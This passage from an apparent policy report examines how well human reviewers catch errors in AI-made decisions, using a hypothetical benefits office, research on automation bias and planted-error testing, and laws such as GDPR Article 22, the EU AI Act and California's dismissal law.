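Officials who review refusals get even less feedback than these doctors did, because nobody tells them a refusal was wrong unless the applicant appeals.

When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, students couldn't tell whether the model's advice was good. The model persuaded 48% of them to abandon a correct answer on the last question after it had given four wrong answers, and 38% after four right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Students also followed the model before it had any track record. In the first experiment, those who initially disagreed with it on the first question switched to its answer 56–80% of the time, depending on the group.

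Giving reviewers feedback can make them less or more likely to accept a wrong answer, depending on how the model has performed before. When the model was always wrong, feedback cut the share of students who accepted the final wrong answer from 48% to 21%. But when the model had been right four times before its final wrong answer, feedback raised the share from 38% to 67%, because it had taught the students to trust the model.

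A benefits office is in much the same position. Its model is right 92% of the time, so officials who received accurate feedback would mostly learn that they can trust it. Feedback would be more useful if it showed them which kinds of cases the model gets wrong, such as those of applicants paid in cash.

A model used in an office would probably be less persuasive than the ones in these experiments. Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible, allowed it to make things up, and chose questions that people find difficult.

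Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found similar behaviour with a chatbot that people were free to ignore, and call it cognitive surrender in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Participants solved puzzles that test whether people override a tempting first answer. The chatbot sometimes gave the right answer and sometimes a confident wrong one. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that people who consulted it scored 25 percentage points higher than those working alone when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

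On those figures, consulting the chatbot would help on average if it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 / 40). Most current models easily exceed that on most tasks. Surrender may be a good strategy for someone doing puzzles, but it is a bad one for a reviewer, whose job is to find the cases where the model is wrong.

Money and feedback made people more careful, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. In a third experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of them a bonus of 20 cents and told them immediately whether each answer was right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

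*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, found that trust in chatbots went with higher accuracy when the chatbot's answer was right and lower accuracy when it was wrong. Telling staff to trust the model less would therefore make them less accurate when the model is right, as well as more accurate when it is wrong.

AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In a 2026 experiment reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers deliberately used a model that usually got the questions wrong. Without it, people answered 27% of the questions correctly and said they didn't know the answer to 44%. With it, they answered 9% correctly and said they didn't know only 3% of the time. Paying people for correct answers raised those last two figures to 16% and 8%.

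The fall in "don't know" answers may matter as much to the benefits office as the fall in accuracy. An official who can't make sense of a file would normally ask a colleague or write to the applicant. If the model has already given an answer, the official may approve it instead.

### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the best evidence that people can resist a machine's mistakes. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses records about the family to score each report from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

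The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions up to the end of 2017.

The staff investigated 66% of the reports marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the tool had marked by mistake. They were even better at picking out families whose scores were too low. Among reports that showed a score of 11–15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited, more than half of the families whose scores had been too low needed services, compared with 15% of the others.

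This finding has limits. The staff still investigated more than half of the reports that the tool had marked by mistake, and they weren't clearly better at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Many of the scores were only slightly wrong. A score counts as wrong here if it differs from the one a working tool would have shown, and some families with correctly low scores may have needed a visit anyway.

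Still, these were trained people making serious decisions under ordinary conditions, so the evidence is more relevant to a benefits office than a puzzle experiment would be. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The staff could hear what the caller said and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned the job before the tool was introduced. The tool gave them only a number, so they had no summary to read in place of the records.

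An office that wants the same result would need to give its officials the whole file and enough time to read it. The effect may also fade as experienced officials leave. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who had only ever worked with the tool would do as well.

### Ignoring good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. In their experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake. The same group later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers.

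This seems to contradict the research on automation bias because people in the two kinds of study saw different things. Dietvorst's participants watched the algorithm make forecasts and then saw how large its errors were. A radiologist given a wrong suggestion, or an official given a wrong refusal, usually doesn't know it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to another difference. Studies of automation bias mostly use tasks such as diagnosis, where a careful person could find the right answer, while studies of aversion mostly use predictions, where everyone is sometimes wrong. Most benefits decisions are closer to diagnosis, so automation bias is probably the greater risk.

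Ignoring good advice can also do harm. In a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors up to six written cases and let half of the doctors use a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be chance. The doctors may have dismissed the model's advice, or they may not have asked it good questions, but either way they gained very little from a tool that was better at the test than they were.

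In the 2026 study *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians were usually right to defer to the AI. They diagnosed each image, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of 499 disagreements, and it was correct in 379 of those. When they rejected its answer, they were right only 32% of the time.

Across all 1,300 assessments, the clinicians corrected 384 of their initial mistakes after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases the AI had agreed with the original diagnosis, so at most 13 of the wrong changes could have come from following its answer. Professors accepted the AI's answers less often than trainees did (66% against 80–84%), but they weren't clearly better at knowing when to reject them. Their rejections were right 42% of the time, compared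 with 47% for senior trainees.

In some workplaces, advice may hardly affect decisions. The trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and found no detectable difference in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is reassuring because it suggests the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but the researchers didn't plant any errors, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have caught them.

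### Following advice selectively

Reviewers may also accept a model's advice about some people more readily than about others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. In one of their Dutch experiments, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. They didn't find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with civil servants, shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful.

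There is some evidence of this from real courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score for each defendant. They overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in who went to jail. In Maryland, judges sentencing violent offences were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly low than one that was mistakenly high. The hotline staff in Allegheny County showed no clear difference by race or neighbourhood poverty in how far they followed the tool.

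Selective review can lead to unfair decisions even when the model is fair. Suppose the benefits office's model wrongly refuses 3,000 eligible applicants born in the country and 3,000 born abroad, out of equal numbers of each. If officials correct half of the first group's refusals and a tenth of the second's, 1,500 people born in the country and 2,700 born abroad are still wrongly denied the benefit. Testing the model alone would show no difference between the groups, so the office would have to measure the share of wrongful refusals that officials correct in each group.

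### When a person and a model do better together

Adding a reviewer usually doesn't give an organisation what it hopes for, a pair that does better than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone did better than the AI and to hurt when the AI alone did better. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks.

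Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. They express the differences in standard deviations, which lets them combine experiments with different scoring systems.

| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
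| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So more capable AI has not solved the problem. The second row is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a test of the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. The results varied widely between experiments, so an office can't use the averages to predict how well its own officials would do.

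The benefits office can work out what its reviewers would need to achieve. Suppose officials review all 100,000 decisions. The model gets 8,000 wrong and 92,000 right, while officials working alone get 5,000 wrong. If *c* is the catch rate and *s* is the share of right decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones, the combination beats the officials only if:

8,000 × (1 − *c*) + 92,000 × *s* < 5,000

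| Right decisions that reviewers spoil | Catch rate needed to beat officials alone |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | above 37.5% |
| 1% | above 49% |
| 2% | above 60.5% |
| 5% | above 95% |

Because the model is right far more often than it is wrong, officials who override even a small share of its correct recommendations introduce many errors. An office that rewarded officials only for the share of the model's mistakes they corrected would encourage these unnecessary overrides.

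As the model improves, it becomes harder for reviewers to improve on its decisions. If it got only 3,000 of 100,000 cases wrong, it would be more accurate than the officials. Reviewers who wrongly changed 1% of its correct decisions would add 970 errors, so they would have to correct about a third of its mistakes just to break even. If they wrongly changed 3%, they would have to correct 97%. This would explain why people and AI together tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the more accurate of the two.

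Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did different parts of the task than when both worked on the same part. They also found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, although a good explanation could make a wrong answer more convincing, as it seems to have done for Jones and colleagues' students. These patterns across very different experiments don't prove that dividing the work or adding explanations caused the improvement.

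Dividing the work makes sense for the benefits office, though. The model could find the evidence in a long file, as it would if ordinary software applied the rule, and the official could decide what it proves. The official would then have to examine the evidence to reach a decision, rather than just review one the model had made. The main risk, as with the Home Office's summaries, is that the model will leave something out.

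## Designing human review that catches errors

Many offices will still let the model decide and have officials check its decisions. The number of errors the officials catch depends on which files they see, whether they already know the model's answer, how long they have, and what happens when they disagree with it. The benefits office can easily work out what each arrangement costs, but it has to test each one to find out how many errors it catches.

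### Which decisions officials check

If officials glance at all 100,000 decisions, the office spends $300,000 a year, including the cost of the model, and 4,800 wrongful refusals remain. More than half of the officials' effort is wasted on approvals, because they don't correct any of the wrongful ones. The office could get the same result for $140,000 less by having them glance at only the 44,000 refusals.

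It could also check those refusals more carefully. Spending $10 on each would pay for 12 minutes of an official's time and bring the total cost, including the model, to $490,000 a year. That is still $2.01 million less than having officials decide every case.

| Review | Yearly cost, including the model | Catch rate | Wrongful refusals left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes on every decision | $300,000 | 20% | 4,800 |
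| 3 minutes on each refusal | $160,000 | 20% | 4,800 |
| 12 minutes on each refusal | $490,000 | 20% | 4,800 |
| 12 minutes on each refusal | $490,000 | 50% | 3,000 |
| 12 minutes on each refusal | $490,000 | 70% | 1,800 |

The last three rows show the same cost in the accounts, but their results differ. A catch rate of 50% only matches the officials' own record. At 20%, the office pays $330,000 more than it would for a brief check of the refusals and gets the same result.

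### Letting the model approve but never refuse

In the 12-minute design, the model can approve an application on its own, but only an official can refuse one. No one checks the approvals, so all 2,000 wrongful ones go out, which costs $4 million a year.

That is no worse than before, since the officials also wrongly approved 2,000 people. But fraud could make it worse. If someone finds wording that the model always accepts, they can reuse it or sell it, and no official will see the same suspicious letter arriving repeatedly. 1,000 successful false claims would cost the office $2 million, almost all of what it saves.

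Checking all 56,000 approvals for $10 each would cost $560,000. The office would recover that cost if officials caught only 14% of the wrongful approvals. But officials would also mistakenly reverse some of the 54,000 correct approvals, and reversing just 1% of them would add 540 wrongful refusals.

A random sample is a reasonable compromise. For $110,000, officials could check 11,000 approvals, including about 390 of the 2,000 wrongful ones. If 1,000 false claims arrived as well, about 190 of them would be in the sample, which should be enough for someone to notice the pattern. To protect eligible people, each approval should stand unless a second official agrees to reverse it.

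A simulation of US food benefits also supports checking more than the cases a model flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares reviewing only AI-flagged cases with reviewing them in addition to ordinary checks. If reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions would reach the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 24 would reach it with ordinary checks as well. These figures depend on assumed detection and correction rates, so they can't show how well real reviewers would do.

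### Deciding before seeing the answer

People tend to defer to an answer they have already seen, so the office could ask officials to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

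| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing people to think restored less than half of the accuracy they had lost to bad advice. Their overall score barely changed, which implies that they did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72%), though that difference may be due to chance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait.

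Participants found the forcing designs more complex than an immediate explanation, and tended to rate lowest the designs that did most to stop them following wrong advice. An office that chose its review screen by staff preference could therefore pick the one that catches the fewest errors. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, which many reviewers may not.

A medical trial found less reason to worry about whether doctors see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

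| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors before seeing any AI advice | 75% |
| Doctors who gave their own opinion first | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two groups could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. They also spent slightly less time on each case (631 seconds versus 688), but that difference wasn't significant either.

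These results are compatible with the meal experiment because the AI was better at the cases than the doctors were and the researchers didn't plant any errors, so following its advice usually helped. Among doctors who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's opinion, but fell in 8%. For an office that mainly wants to catch the model's mistakes, Buçinca and colleagues' results on questions with wrong advice are more relevant.

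Everett and colleagues also found that doctors' answers could influence the AI's. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A doctor might take this agreement as confirmation when the model was partly repeating the doctor's own answers. The benefits office can avoid this problem by running the model before the official writes anything and keeping its answer hidden.

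But hiding the model's answer achieves nothing if officials know that they see only refusals, which is another reason to include the 11,000 approvals. One file in five would then be an approval, so officials couldn't be sure that the model had refused the applicant. They would still be right four times out of five if they guessed "refused", but hiding the answer better would cost more.

### Warning officials about doubtful answers

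The office could tell officials how far to trust the answer instead of hiding it. The team that ran the earlier trial in Pakistan tested this approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint. Seventy-two doctors trained to use language models diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

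One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a coloured signal for each case. The colour showed the average confidence in the recommendation reported by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Red meant below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant above that but below 100%, and green meant 100%.

The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of that gain came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on each of those cases rose by about 15 points. This is encouraging, particularly because both groups already had some training.

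The size of the benefit is uncertain, however. The doctors received both warnings together, so the trial can't show whether the colours or the reminder helped. The overall score also combines cases with good and bad advice, so it is hard to tell whether the warnings led some doctors to reject correct recommendations. The researchers plan to release the participants' data when a journal publishes the paper.

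A bigger concern for an office is that the models behind the colours may miss the errors that models tend to make themselves. The researchers had planted the errors in their study, and those may be easier for another model to spot. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. If all three models treat a missing payslip as a lack of proof of income, Ela's refusal is marked green, and the official may be even less likely to question it.

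Asking three other models to rate each of the 44,000 refusals would cost $66,000 a year at $0.50 a rating. Before paying for that, the office should check what colour its known wrongful refusals would get.

### How long officials have

A review can be too short for the reviewer to find any errors. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 60,000 hours if each denial had taken 12 minutes.

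Cigna's system, PXDX, compared each patient's diagnosis with a fixed list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for it. The list was more than a decade old, and the system was not a language model. Doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The company also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

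Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, which it approves automatically when the diagnosis codes are correct. It said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it didn't answer detailed questions about the figures. It also said the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. That is true of the treatment under review, but the patient may still have to pay for it.

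The figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong, and a mismatched code can be a good reason not to pay. But a doctor who doesn't open the file can't tell whether the mismatch justifies a denial. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected that he lacked vitamin D, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test until an outside reviewer found, seven months after it was done, that it had been necessary.

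Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. He also said reviewing small claims could cost more than paying them. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would add 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. At that price the denials would have lost money, so they could save money only if doctors spent almost no time on them.

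Reviewers who are given more time may not use it to check the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on financial drafts, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. When the researchers told the model that only 3% had an error, it looked up about seven fewer lines per draft. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error. The study suggests a useful check for the benefits office, though it isn't direct evidence about people.

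The office could record which pages officials open. If they miss Ela's wrongful refusal because they didn't open the letter on page nine, they may need more time or a screen that shows them the letter. If they read the letter and still refuse her, more time won't help, and the office should explain the rule better.

A clearer screen may save reviewers time without helping them catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), researchers redesigned the screen people used to check an AI agent's work so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. An office that allows 12 minutes for each review shouldn't cut that to six just because staff say a new screen makes the job easier.

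Long sessions may also make officials less careful. The European Union limits airport staff to 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. The office could test this by comparing the share of errors its officials catch early and late in a shift.

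### What it costs to disagree

Suppose an official can confirm a refusal with one click but has to spend 15 minutes writing reasons to reverse it. The official's target is to review 40 refusals in an eight-hour day, and about five or six of them are wrong. Reversing them all would take about 80 extra minutes, which would leave the official almost seven files short. If the manager tracks only the number of files reviewed, as Cigna did in its scorecards, the official has a good reason to let doubtful refusals stand.

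The office could remove that incentive by not counting the extra 15 minutes against the target. At a catch rate of 50%, this would cost $37,500 a year for 3,000 reversals. The office could also ask officials to give a short reason whichever way they decide, such as the page that shows why the applicant doesn't qualify. Officials who can't find that page would have reason to review the case again.

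There is little direct evidence on how much inconvenience deters people from overriding a computer. The hotline staff in Allegheny County turned down about a third of the "mandatory" investigations even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, so experienced staff may put up with some inconvenience when they think the computer is wrong. But a limit of 255 characters, like the one at the Department of Veterans Affairs, would discourage almost anyone.

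Making it easier to disagree than to agree would cause the opposite problem. Officials could clear difficult files by approving them, and wrongful approvals would rise.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Most research on human oversight of AI consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The office can't learn from this research what share of errors its own reviewers catch, but it can measure that share with a method airports use every day.

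Real bombs and guns are so rare that an airport can't judge its staff by how many they find. Many airports therefore use software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of some real bags, usually 1–4%, and tells the screener straight away whether the item was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that many countries require this. At many airports in the European Union, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

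The benefits office could take 200 wrongful refusals that it found while testing the model, change the names and dates, and mix them in with the real files over a year. Reviewing them would cost $2,000. If officials caught 40, the catch rate would be 20%, and the margin of error at 95% confidence would be:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 5.5 percentage points

The true rate would probably be between 14.5% and 25.5%, so between about 4,470 and 5,130 wrongful refusals would be getting through. Officials would need to catch at least 114 of the 200 for the office to be confident that the rate was above 50%.

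Two hundred planted files are enough to test the team but not each official. The 44,000 reviews take 8,800 hours, which is work for about six people, so each would see only about 33 planted files. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport. They found that each screener had to see about 100 planted images before their score was reliable enough to give a first indication of performance, and more if the score would have consequences for the screener. The number could be different for benefits officials, but the office shouldn't discipline someone on the basis of 33 files.

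Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted images also tended to find more of the real items. But screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images. One reason may be that some planted images look wrong. In the 2022 study, screeners judged that 34% of them had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

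Planted files would probably also overstate how well the office's officials catch errors, because the office would choose cases where experienced people already agreed on the answer. As a stricter check, the office could have two other officials each decide the same 400 files that reviewers had recently confirmed as refusals, without telling them why. This would cost $20,000. If the catch rate was 20%, about 45 of the 400 applicants would be found eligible, compared with about 29 if it was 50%.

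The office also needs to plant correct refusals, because an official who reversed every refusal would catch every planted error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, but also with 10% of the correct assessments. If officials reversed refusals at those rates, they would correct 2,640 wrongful ones and approve 3,800 people who didn't qualify, at a cost of $7.6 million. The office would then have 9,160 wrong decisions, more than the 8,000 the model makes alone.

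### Keeping officials able to decide

People can lose a skill when software does most of a task for them. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

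The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. It also measured a visual skill, and reading a benefits file may be different. But the doctors were experienced, and the fall appeared within months.

Officials who review only refusals would get a distorted picture of the job, because six out of seven of the applicants they see don't qualify. New recruits might never learn what an ordinary eligible claim looks like. The office would also have too few officials if it had to stop using the AI system, because deciding all 100,000 applications by hand takes about 31 full-time officials, while reviewing the refusals takes six.

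The office could have its reviewers decide 2,000 randomly chosen files a year without seeing the model's answer, taking the full 30 minutes for each. That's more than one file per official every working day, and it would cost $50,000. If other officials determined the right answers, the office could also check whether its reviewers' error rate was rising above the original 5%. A sample of 2,000 files would be large enough to show a rise to 7%. Nobody has shown how much practice is enough, so the office should increase the number of files if accuracy falls.

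Adding this to the 12-minute reviews, the sampled approvals, the planted files and the check on confirmed refusals would bring the yearly cost to about $670,000. The office would still save about $1.8 million compared with having officials decide everything.

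## Legal duties, appeals and withdrawal

European law and a growing number of US state laws require a person to take part in some automated decisions. They rarely specify how long that person must spend or how many errors the person must catch, so a reviewer who corrects almost nothing could still satisfy some of these laws.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Anyone affected must be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a person step in.

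In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee confirm each result. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but said that the weights behind it were a trade secret and that its customers made the actual decisions.

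According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the result to OQ, because SCHUFA would say it hadn't made the decision and the bank wouldn't know how the score worked.

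The case involved two companies, but the same reasoning might apply to a single office whose officials nearly always follow its model. Officials who only glance at the benefits office's 44,000 refusals confirm 42,800 of them, or 97%. A perfect reviewer would still confirm 86%, because most of the refusals are right, so a high confirmation rate alone doesn't show that officials are rubber-stamping the refusals. A court would learn more from the share of wrong refusals that officials catch, the time they spend on each file and the pages they open.

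Guidance from the EU's data protection regulators describes real human involvement in similar terms. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An official who sees only the model's summary wouldn't meet that standard. The right to contest a decision is easier to satisfy without a real review, since an official could reread the same summary and send the same answer.

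### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. These include many of the systems used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

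An office could comply with much of this on paper by showing staff a slide about automation bias and adding an override button. Even after 20 hours of training, the doctors in the Pakistan trial scored lower when errors were planted. The act sets no minimum share of a system's errors that reviewers must catch. It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, and usually requires two people to confirm each match separately.

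These duties don't apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as benefits and hiring, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

### State insurance laws and the federal challenge

A doctor's quick signature might satisfy a law like Iowa's, which bans refusals based solely on AI. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in 2025, is stricter. It allows only a doctor or another qualified professional to decide that care isn't medically necessary, and requires them to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history.

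A reviewer who spent 1.2 seconds on a file, the average at Cigna in 2022, couldn't have considered either. But the refusal letter would look the same as one from a careful reviewer, so a regulator would need the insurer's logs to tell them apart.

These laws also generally don't cover Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law exempts the plans from state insurance rules other than those on licensing and solvency. Medicare has its own rule that these insurers must base decisions on each patient's circumstances.

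KFF Health News reported that the Trump administration wants to override state regulation of AI more broadly. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so insurers still have to follow these rules unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. Companies reasonably complain about having to comply with many different state laws, but removing those laws without a national replacement would leave some patients with less protection.

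### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on automated discipline and dismissal that takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use a result that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

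A reviewer who checks a result only against the data that produced it can miss errors in that data. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing someone for missing six shifts, but the employee was at work and the badge reader was broken. A reviewer who checks only the badge records might satisfy the law, but will find six absences and confirm the dismissal. Asking the supervisor would reveal the error.

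An earlier version of the bill would have required an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law is also narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed even the narrower law because of compliance costs and potential penalties, Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported.

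The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, which may be less than a proper investigation costs, though a court can also award damages and legal fees. The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer may claim that a manager's opinion mattered more than the software. But once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a reason to record what their reviewers did.

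### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most expect people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which they usually can't do. He argued that requiring oversight then makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame for its errors onto front-line staff.

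Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

However, dropping the oversight requirement wouldn't improve the tools, and some reviewers do catch errors, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did. A right to human review also gives someone like Ela, the applicant paid in cash, access to a person who can reverse the decision to refuse her. Green's alternative could also become a formality if an agency wrote a weak justification and busy legislators approved it without reading it.

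I think Green is right that a reviewer's presence isn't evidence of safety, but that is a reason to strengthen the rules rather than abandon them. If the benefits office's plan depends on officials catching half of the wrongful refusals, the office should have to show that they can catch that many before it launches the model. Blaming the model won't protect the office, judging by the ruling on the humanities grants.

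### What appeals can measure

Appeals are not a reliable safeguard, and the overturn rate is not reliable proof that a system fails, although agencies often cite the first and critics the second. The three offices below show why. They have the same number of appeals and the same overturn rate, and the example assumes that the appeal body is always right.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
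| All refusals | 44,000 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 600 | 6,000 | 22,000 |
| Wrongful refusals appealed | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Correct refusals appealed | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Overturn rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all refusals that are wrong | 1.4% | 13.6% | 50% |

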